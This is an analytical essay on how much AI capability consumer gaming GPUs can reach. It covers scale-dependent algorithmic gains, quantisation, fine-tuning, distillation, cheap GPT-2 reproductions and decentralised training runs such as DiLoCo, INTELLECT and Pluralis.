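If an algorithm improves training efficiency more at larger scales, someone training with less compute on gaming cards gains less from it than a frontier developer does. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Many forecasts instead assume that efficiency improves at the same rate at every amount of compute, so if frontier developers gain a factor of 3 a year, someone with gaming cards does too.

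Eight RTX 5090s show how much this could matter. At 35% utilisation, a little below the 40% assumed for a well-run cluster, in one year they perform

8 × (2.095 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.85 × 10^22 FLOP

If the gain in Davidson's example rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, the eight-card run would improve by a factor of about 2, compared with 4 for the 10^25 FLOP run. The measured exponents imply a larger gap for the Transformer, whose advantage over an LSTM would be about eight times as large at 10^25 FLOP as in the eight-card run.

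The difference is less extreme than the paper's small-scale results might suggest, though. A single RTX 5090 can perform 10^16 FLOP in two minutes. Eight of them running for a year can perform slightly more than the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their total of 3,360. Owners of gaming cards who are willing to wait can therefore reach the scale where the Transformer brings large gains. They are at a disadvantage with methods that help only above that scale, which may include whatever frontier developers adopt next.

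Some measured algorithmic progress also comes from larger compute budgets, without any new invention. Compute budgets for notable models have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as budgets grow, even if the Transformer stays the same. For a series of mixture-of-experts models of increasing size, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over LSTMs rises 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of 2. A developer whose compute stays fixed does not get the 63% annual increase.

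Davidson argues that this barely distorts the figures AI companies use internally, because they probably compare models only a short time apart. In another invented example, a company trains with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 FLOP the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of 3.3. At the first year's compute, the new methods show a gain of 2.5. The bias is modest because the two runs differ by only a factor of three, compared with a factor of 540 between the eight gaming cards and a 10^25 FLOP run.

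Scale also affects who can discover such methods. A method that helps greatly at 10^25 FLOP may look useless or even harmful in a small test, so a researcher with a few graphics cards would reasonably drop it.

### The case that most of the gain is data

Part of what these studies call algorithmic progress may be better training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argued this, but also reported signs that new designs and optimisers were starting to matter more. Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a public model recipe and a public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from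 pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered using a trained classifier.

Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han used scores on ten fairly easy question sets. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes alone cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. That is a third of the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains, so here too the improvements overlapped.

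This is the most encouraging evidence for owners of gaming cards. A single RTX 5090 can perform 10^19 FLOP in about a day and a half, and anyone can download the filtered text. Small models may benefit more from filtering than large ones, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Strict filtering can harm large models, which need so much text that they must then train on the same pages repeatedly.

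The result conflicts somewhat with a large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference, since filtering that favours clear, educational prose should help more with multiple-choice questions than with tasks such as programming. Patel and Han note that most of the collections they tried are selections from the same archive of web pages, and that nobody can keep improving a fixed archive indefinitely. They did not test synthetic data, meaning text written by other models.

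They also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. They think much of it went into making huge runs possible, by preventing crashes, memory shortages and unstable training.

### The 2026 loss curves

All these estimates stop in 2025 or earlier, and progress in pretraining seems to have sped up since. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI base models (the versions before post-training) since GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

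Multiplying the efficiency rates above by seven would be a mistake, because loss depends on compute and data as well as algorithms. Converting a fall in loss into a compute-equivalent gain requires knowing how much compute each model used. If OpenAI just trained much larger models in 2026, the change does not increase what gaming cards can train.

The commenter gw proposes something close to that in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it had previously been unable to exploit. The curve fits this reading fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though they were nearly three years apart. A long stall would make the later slope look steep by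 comparison. Mowshowitz also mentions that the test sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the period, which the figures may not correct for.

Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, cautions that loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and many of the recent gains came from it. The curves are therefore evidence of fast progress at two frontier companies, but they don't directly show what a small run can achieve.

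### Eight gaming cards and a 10^25 FLOP model

Suppose someone with eight RTX 5090s wants to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP, using a single year-long run. The cards provide 1.85 × 10^22 FLOP, so methods would have to improve by a factor of about 540. At a steady gain of g per year, that takes

years = ln 540 / ln g

| Gain per year | Where the rate comes from | Years to a factor of 540 |
|---|---|---|
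| 1.3 | Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10^16 FLOP | 24 |
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, recipes and data together | 14 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | 8.5 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 |
| 16 | Catching up with existing models, median | 2.3 |

The first rate, a 20-fold gain over 11 years, is probably too pessimistic because it describes runs far smaller than this one. The rate of 2.1 a year comes from runs of the right scale, but most of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Excluding that 352-fold gain leaves a gain of about 9.6-fold over the six years from 2017 to 2023, or 1.46-fold a year. At that rate the wait would be nearly 17 years, so an estimate of six to nine years assumes another advance as valuable as the Transformer.

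The last row shows the shortest wait, but it depends on the assumption that the catch-up rate of 2023 to 2025 continues and applies to runs this small. It also includes all the help a newcomer gets from stronger models. Someone who only wanted to match the older model's test scores, and could learn from a stronger model, might do so in a few years.

These rates could fall if developers run short of good text or of simple improvements, and they could rise if AI systems take over more of the research. Faster gaming cards would also shorten the wait. Between the GTX 580 and the RTX 5090, speed grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that pace, combined with an algorithmic gain of 2.1 times a year, the wait would fall from 8.5 years to about six.

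The target in this example is fixed, but training compute for frontier language models is growing fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Better algorithms bring today's models within reach of smaller machines, but they do not by themselves narrow the distance to the frontier, because frontier developers can use any published method that a hobbyist can.

The calculation also leaves out memory. By the Chinchilla formula, the best use of 1.85 × 10^22 FLOP is to train a model with about 7 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training it takes about 112 GB, so an ordinary Transformer of that size could be split across the eight cards, which have 256 GB in total. The cards could train a model with at most 16 billion parameters. This seriously limits mixture-of-experts models, because every expert takes up memory even when it is idle. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters,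 about 42 times that maximum.

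## What a single gaming card can do now

A person with one gaming card can run a model that someone else has trained, adapt it to a new purpose, or train a new one from scratch. These uses differ mainly in how much memory they need. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, while running a finished model takes 2 or fewer.

### Fitting a model onto the card

Quantisation means storing each parameter in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so most parameters have to move to a nearby value. The usual method divides the parameters into small groups and gives each group its own scale, s:

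q = round(w / s), and later w ≈ s × q

Here w is the original parameter and q is the small whole number that replaces it. If s is 0.02, a parameter of 0.047 is stored as 2, which the card converts back to 0.04. Rounding errors like this partly cancel out when the network adds up thousands of products.

Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. They take up

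- 27 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 54 GB in 16-bit form
- 27 × 10^9 × 1 byte = 27 GB in 8-bit form
- 27 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB in 4-bit form

The scaling factors also take up memory, and people who quantise models usually keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. The 4-bit version is therefore about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. Popular AI's *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (2026) calls a 24 GB card workable and a 32 GB card comfortable.

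Compressing a model much below 4 bits per parameter lowers its accuracy. Bonsai 2 27B is a 7.2 GB version of the same model in which each parameter has only three possible values. In one hobbyist's small test on an RTX 3090 (Bartlett 2026, *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*), it produced text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version but got 12 of 47 test items right instead of 19.

A card also needs memory for the text it is working on. It stores intermediate results for every token so far, for the attention step to reuse, and these can take up as much memory as the model. Speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, because the card must read all the active parameters to produce each token. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB a second, so with a 17 GB model it can produce at most about 105 tokens a second, unless it uses a shortcut such as guessing several tokens ahead.

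### The gap in August 2025

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any kind. It found that models running on a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, could match the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

To decide which models fit, Epoch assumed 4-bit quantisation at an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter, including the scales. A model with 40 billion parameters needs 21.6 GB for its weights. Working space for 8,000 tokens adds about 7 GB and the supporting software another 2 GB, for a total of about 31 GB, which fits on a 32 GB card. The limit for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, was 28 billion parameters.

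| Measure | What it tests | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on several tests | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Very hard science questions | 7.4 |
| LM Arena | Votes by users comparing two answers | 12.4 |

On GPQA-Diamond, for instance, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025. The four measures partly overlap, because the combined index at that time included both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

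Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena figure fits that warning, since users' votes are harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions. The memory assumption is also generous, because reasoning models often write 20,000 tokens before they finish, which by Epoch's estimate takes about 16 GB of memory. That would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters, though newer designs need less memory per token.

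Epoch's data ends in August 2025, with the release of GPT-5. At that point the small models were catching up with the frontier in LM Arena, improving by 125 rating points a year while frontier models improved by 80.

### The gap in late 2026

More recent estimates of the lag mostly cover open-weight models of any size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. The leading model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at the same level earlier, which would make the true lag longer.

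Other estimates of the lag range from four to ten months. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in computer security at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

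None of the leading open-weight models fits on a single gaming card. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 590 GB at 0.54 bytes each. Holding them would take 19 RTX 5090s, not counting any working space. The largest open version of Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and would need 41.

Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters for each token, so an owner could in principle keep the rest in the computer's main memory. But the computer would have to read about 30 GB of active parameters per token, and the main memory of a typical desktop delivers around 83 GB a second. Even if a desktop could hold 590 GB, it would produce fewer than three tokens a second, and a 110,000-token task would take about 11 hours.

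#### Models that do fit

The fifth version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score on nine tests, is the best indicator of where one-card models stand. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a week later, scored 46.

Qwen3.8 27B, Nanbeige4.3-33B and the 26-billion-parameter Inkling 2 Mini are all small enough for an RTX 5090, and each scores 20 in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). GPT-6 Luna, a cheap closed model, scores 28 and costs $0.15 per task.

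Cards with less memory can only run weaker models. MiniCPM5, which has 15 billion parameters, would need about 8 GB at 4 bits per parameter and scores 11. Artificial Analysis ranks that as the highest score among open-weight models that use fewer than 4 billion parameters per token, but the category excludes Inkling 2 Mini because of its repeated layers.

Inkling 2 Mini's unusual design suits gaming cards. Twelve of its 24 layers run three times for every token, so it does more arithmetic without using more memory. Thinking Machines Lab also quantised the model before release, mostly to 4 and 8 bits, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

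These scores look much worse than Epoch's finding from 2025, in large part because of the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists a score of 52 for that model on an earlier version of the index. In the new version, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Some of that growth comes from a scale that spreads all models further apart. For example, the difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 points to 20.

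Alibaba's own results are more favorable: Qwen3.8 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from six months earlier, on some programming and computer-use benchmarks, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (智东西, 2026). The report also quotes a blogger who cautions that most of the published scores still need independent confirmation.

No one has published an estimate, in months, of how far one-card models lag behind the frontier in late 2026. The lag is almost certainly longer than Kimi's three months, because the best one-card models score less than half as much as Kimi. Six months still looks about right on benchmarks that developers choose themselves, but a year or more is plausible on private tests, so Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months is now probably on the optimistic side.

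### Adapting a model

Adapting a model, or fine-tuning it, means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. By the 16-byte rule, fine-tuning all of a 33-billion-parameter model takes about 530 GB. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small correction to them:

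W' = W + B × A

W is one of the model's matrices, with d rows and d columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r (the rank) is a small number such as 16. Their product is the same size as W. If d is 4,096, W has 16.8 million parameters, while B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Only B and A need gradients and Adam's running averages. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

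The fixed parameters still have to be on the card. QLoRA, a 2023 method from Dettmers and three colleagues at the University of Washington, stores them in 4 bits. This allows 16 possible values, which QLoRA spaces more closely near zero, where most parameters lie. The card converts each block back to 16 bits just before using it, computes how B and A should change, and discards the converted copy. If memory briefly runs short, the program moves some of Adam's averages to the computer's main memory.

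Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to turn LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, into chatbots. They adapted the 33-billion-parameter version in under 12 hours on a single 24 GB gaming card, and the 65-billion-parameter version in 24 hours on a 48 GB professional card. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 general questions, the smaller chatbot got 97.8% of ChatGPT's score and the larger one got 99.3%. The test is a weak measure of knowledge or reasoning because it mostly rewards a fluent and helpful style.

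The adaptation also used very little compute compared with the original training in Meta's datacenter, which supplied nearly all of the chatbot's knowledge. An RTX 4090 running at full speed for 12 hours performs about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Meta trained the 33-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took around 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 40,000 times as much.

Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning when they tried to teach a model programming and mathematics from billions of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on smaller datasets and in reinforcement learning, where each attempt at a problem gives the model very little new information to store. These results suggest that one card is enough to redirect abilities a model already has, but is much less suited to teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

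### Training from nothing

In late 2022 Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein, then at the University of Maryland, asked how good a language model they could train on one card in one day. Their paper, *Cramming*, required the network to start from random parameters, with no help from an existing model. They used an RTX 2080 Ti gaming card and two workstation cards, the A4000 and A6000, and trained a network like the smaller version of BERT.

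The model trained on the A6000 averaged about 79 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with about 81 for BERT. The card could have performed at most 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP during training, less than a twentieth of the upper limit for BERT's training. Geiping and Goldstein tried many changes to the network's design and found that most made little difference to how much it learned from a given amount of compute. Most of the useful changes either let the card process more text per hour or improved the choice of text.

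#### The falling price of GPT-2

GPT-2 is harder to reproduce, but programmers have done it often enough to show a trend. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published most of the well-known reproductions as free code. He estimates that the original cost about $43,000 to train.

| Run | Date | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 2019 | 32 TPU chips | 168 hours | About $43,000 |
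| llm.c | July 2024 | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| nanochat | January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3 hours | $73 |
| nanochat | March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.8 hours | About $43 |

The last cost is based on a rental price of $3 an hour per H100. Not all the runs had the same goal. For llm.c, Karpathy trained a network with GPT-2's design and size, while nanochat uses a newer design and only has to match GPT-2's average score on 22 tests.

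The price fell about a thousandfold in seven years, but much of that came from cheaper hardware. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s perform about 2 × 10^19 FLOP in 1.8 hours, while the original run used about 10^21 FLOP. Better methods and training text therefore cut the compute needed by about 50-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to several of the slower estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency. The true saving may be a little smaller, because the recent runs did part of their arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

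All three reproductions ran on datacenter chips, but a gaming card could have run them. The March 2026 run used 14.4 H100-hours, and an RTX 5090 would need almost three days to do the same computation. Training a model of GPT-2's size takes about 25 GB of memory, plus space for intermediate results, which fit in the card's remaining few gigabytes if it processes only a few examples at a time.

In a year at 40% utilisation, an RTX 5090 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is enough to train a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest that fits on the card, on about 220 billion tokens. If the 50-fold saving also applied to a run of that length, matching the result with 2019 methods would take 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

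The models that people actually run on gaming cards took far more. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, one of the models in Epoch's comparison, on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual formula that is

6 × (32.8 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

A single RTX 5090 would need about 2,700 years to train this model. Training would also take more than 500 GB of memory, which is more than the card has, although the finished model fits on the card if its weights are stored at 4 bits each.

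### Learning from a larger model

Small models have improved partly through distillation, in which a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student tries to match the teacher's probability for every possible answer:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(k) × log p_student(k)

where k runs over the possible answers, or over the possible next tokens in a language model. Ordinary text shows only which word came next. A teacher might give "cat" a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "car" almost nothing, which also tells the student that a dog would have been a sensible guess. The student therefore learns more from each example.

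Companies that sell access to closed models usually reveal few or none of these probabilities. Outsiders can still collect the teacher's written answers and train on them as ordinary text. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found that small models trained this way on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style and impressed human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

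Training on the outputs of reasoning models gave stronger results, because those outputs contain the steps of a solution as well as the answer. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. One of the smaller models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch's data, compared with 47% for Alibaba's standard version.

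For comparison, DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter model, without a teacher, and the model reached only 55% on GPQA-Diamond. Distillation gave a better result with much less computation, but only because DeepSeek had already trained R1.

The amount of copied text can be tiny. To make s1-32B, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and brought the GPQA-Diamond score to 59.6%. When the team replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's, the score rose to 63.6%. An RTX 5090 would need about 33 hours to do the same arithmetic. It lacks the memory to train all the model's parameters, but it could probably train a low-rank correction with QLoRA.

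That makes distillation practical on a gaming card, provided that a datacenter has already produced a capable small model to start from and a larger one to copy. Most of the ability now found on gaming cards comes from models that companies trained with 10^24 FLOP or more, then compressed through distillation and quantisation to fit into 32 GB. A card's owner can run these models within a year or so of the frontier, but could not have trained them. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to keep becoming available to anyone in less than a year. That depends on companies with large clusters continuing to release their models' weights.

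## Training over the internet on scattered cards

One gaming card is far too slow to train a large model, but people own many millions of them. Several projects have tried to combine such cards over the internet. If these projects succeeded at a large enough scale, training a large model would no longer require a datacenter.

Large companies also train over long distances, but they do so because a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this kind of run "distributed training" because one company coordinates all the sites, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Gaming cards matter only for what the paper calls "decentralised training", in which many separate owners contribute computers.

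### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary data parallelism, chips average their gradients after every step. In a datacenter they do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

A home internet connection is far too slow for that. Suppose a card has to send an update for a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, over a connection that uploads 50 megabits a second:

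7 × 10^9 × 2 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 1.12 × 10^11 bits

1.12 × 10^11 / (5 × 10^7) = 2,240 seconds, or about 37 minutes

An H100 could send the same update over NVLink in a few hundredths of a second. One recent run of a similar size took 60,000 steps, so at 37 minutes per upload, the uploads alone would take more than four years. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates a total of 5,000 years over a typical home connection. Coates and colleagues had the same problem with Ethernet in 2013 and solved it by buying a faster network, but home users can't do that, so they have to send less data.

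### Training apart and averaging

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known way to send less. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, starts by giving each site a full copy of the model, with parameters θ. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. Site i then has slightly different parameters, θ_i. The k sites average their changes and apply the result to the shared model:

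Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θ_i)

new θ = θ − η × Δ

Here η is the size of the shared step. The full method adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier changes forward. Every site then starts again from the new θ.

With H set to 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often. In the example above, 60,000 steps would need 120 uploads, taking about three days in total.

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training a 150-million-parameter model across eight sites. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The largest model they tried had 400 million parameters.

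Developers can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers to fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used both methods. From every block of 4,096 changes, each participant sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits per block, compared with 65,536 for sending every change at 2 bytes each. This 73-fold reduction would cut the 37-minute upload to about 31 seconds.

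DiLoCo does not reduce the memory needed at each site, however. Every site has to hold the whole model, so a site with one 32 GB gaming card is still limited to about 2 billion parameters. Training a larger model on such cards requires either splitting the model between them or using them for a different task.

### Volunteers who generate the data

The first large successes with volunteers' gaming cards used the cards to generate training data and trained the network on a central server. In 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, a Go program that copied the method of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Leela Chess Zero followed in 2018. Each volunteer's computer downloaded the current network, played games against itself and uploaded the records for the server to train on. In 2019 Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine, in the final of a major computer-chess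 championship.

This works well over slow connections because game records are tiny and volunteers don't have to wait for each other. Most of the computation also goes into playing the games, as it did for AlphaZero. The networks were small enough to fit easily on a gaming card, with around 50 million parameters in the largest versions of Leela Zero.

Reinforcement learning for language models can be split up in a similar way. Many computers generate attempts at problems, and a smaller group uses the scored attempts to adjust the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the first large run of this kind, in which the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model over a network that anyone could join. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and the computers generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

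At 16 bits, INTELLECT-2 takes up 64 GB, so a contributor needed at least three 24 GB gaming cards or one large datacenter chip to run it. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say a general weakness in this kind of training may have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained the successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

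### Pluralis's runs on gaming cards

The company Pluralis Research has gone furthest in pretraining language models on gaming cards. It splits a model into stages of a few layers each. Every card holds one stage, and several cards hold copies of the same stage.

Splitting the model solves the memory problem but creates more traffic, because each stage has to send its results to the next. For Pluralis-8B, trained from May to June 2026, one text of 4,096 tokens would have produced 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) avoided this by designing the layers so that their outputs vary in only about 51 directions instead of 5,120. A card can then send 51 numbers per token and the next card can reconstruct the rest exactly, which makes the message 100 times smaller.

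Copies of the same stage also have to stay similar. Every 20 steps, they averaged 5% of their parameters while training continued, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

The model has 8.6 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP. Its loss stayed close to that of a comparison run on an ordinary cluster. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows that unreliable computers did little harm, but not how much the compression affected the loss.

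#### How much of the work gaming cards did

Avraham and colleagues describe the 330 contributing machines as predominantly consumer GPUs, but only 55% had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090. Another 23% had workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a datacenter chip.

The gaming cards' share of the computing power was much smaller than their share of the contributors. Pluralis limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time and added 44 machines of its own. About 49% of contributors had an RTX 4090 or 5090 in late May, and about 40% did in late June. Even at the higher share, or about 30 cards, and even if all of them had been RTX 5090s, they would have supplied about 6,300 TFLOP/s, less than a sixth of the run's total of 39,749. Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages alone supplied 30% of the total.

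Many of the gaming cards were probably in rented servers rather than gamers' homes. The median contributor had 504 GB of main memory and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s, which suggests a server. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs combine home computers with machines from cloud companies and GPU marketplaces.

The earlier run, Node0-7.5B, involved more people. Snewin reports over 1,700 "consumer-grade" GPUs in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. But the model trained on only 36.6 billion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. A single RTX 5090 at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in under eight months, if the model fitted in its memory. Pluralis-8B used much more compute, but eight RTX 5090s at the same utilisation could match it in about 17.5 months.

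### Runs that linked datacenter chips

The other well-known runs used the internet to connect groups of datacenter chips. *INTELLECT-1*, also from Prime Intellect, used DiLoCo with up to 14 machines of eight H100s each. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) calls it the first globally trained language model with 10 billion parameters, and thanks individuals and companies such as Hugging Face for lending the machines. The machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent around eight minutes exchanging updates.

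Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs. Anyone could join without permission, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia datacenter chips that cost far more than gaming cards. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, so the run typically used at least 135 B200s. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for 70 seconds.

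Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% to Llama 2's 84.3%. Covenant-72B roughly matched a model almost three years older, which is respectable given that Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

A third project, Nous Research's Consilience, runs on the company's Psyche network. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the network's nodes as spread across data centers. Consilience had 40 billion parameters and trained on more tokens than Covenant-72B, yet it scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would give.

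| Run | Date | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 | 1,000 | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 | 1,200 | 2.9 × 10^23 | Mostly datacenter machines |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 | 36.6 | 1.6 × 10^21 | Over 1,700 "consumer-grade" GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 | 1,100 | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 participants, 8 or more B200s each |
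| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 | 500 | 3.1 × 10^22 | Gaming, workstation and datacenter cards |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 | 62.4 | 4.9 × 10^21 | Mixed |

Most of the compute figures are estimates, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. By that measure, Pluralis-8B was the largest run with a substantial number of gaming cards, and it used about a tenth as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. Pluralis-13B had more parameters, but it was a short test of a new version of the software. Covenant-72B used about 15 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B.

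### What holds gaming cards back

#### Memory

Training one copy of a 72-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of at least 36 RTX 5090s, by the 16-byte rule. Pluralis keeps some of the numbers used in training in the computer's main memory instead of on the card, so contributors needed 80 GB of main memory as well as a card with 24 GB. Few gaming computers have that much main memory.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a different solution, in which each worker trains one block of layers towards its own goal, without needing signals from the other blocks. A small text model trained this way reached a loss of 1.36, close to the figure of about 1.32 for an ordinary model, and each worker used only a few gigabytes of memory. The experiments ran on datacenter-class chips, and nobody has shown that the method works for large models.

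#### Connection speed

Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at around 60 Mbit/s. Avraham and colleagues estimated that a Pluralis-8B contributor might need to send and receive 113 to 186 Mbit/s even after compression, so they admitted only machines that could download at 200 Mbit/s or more.

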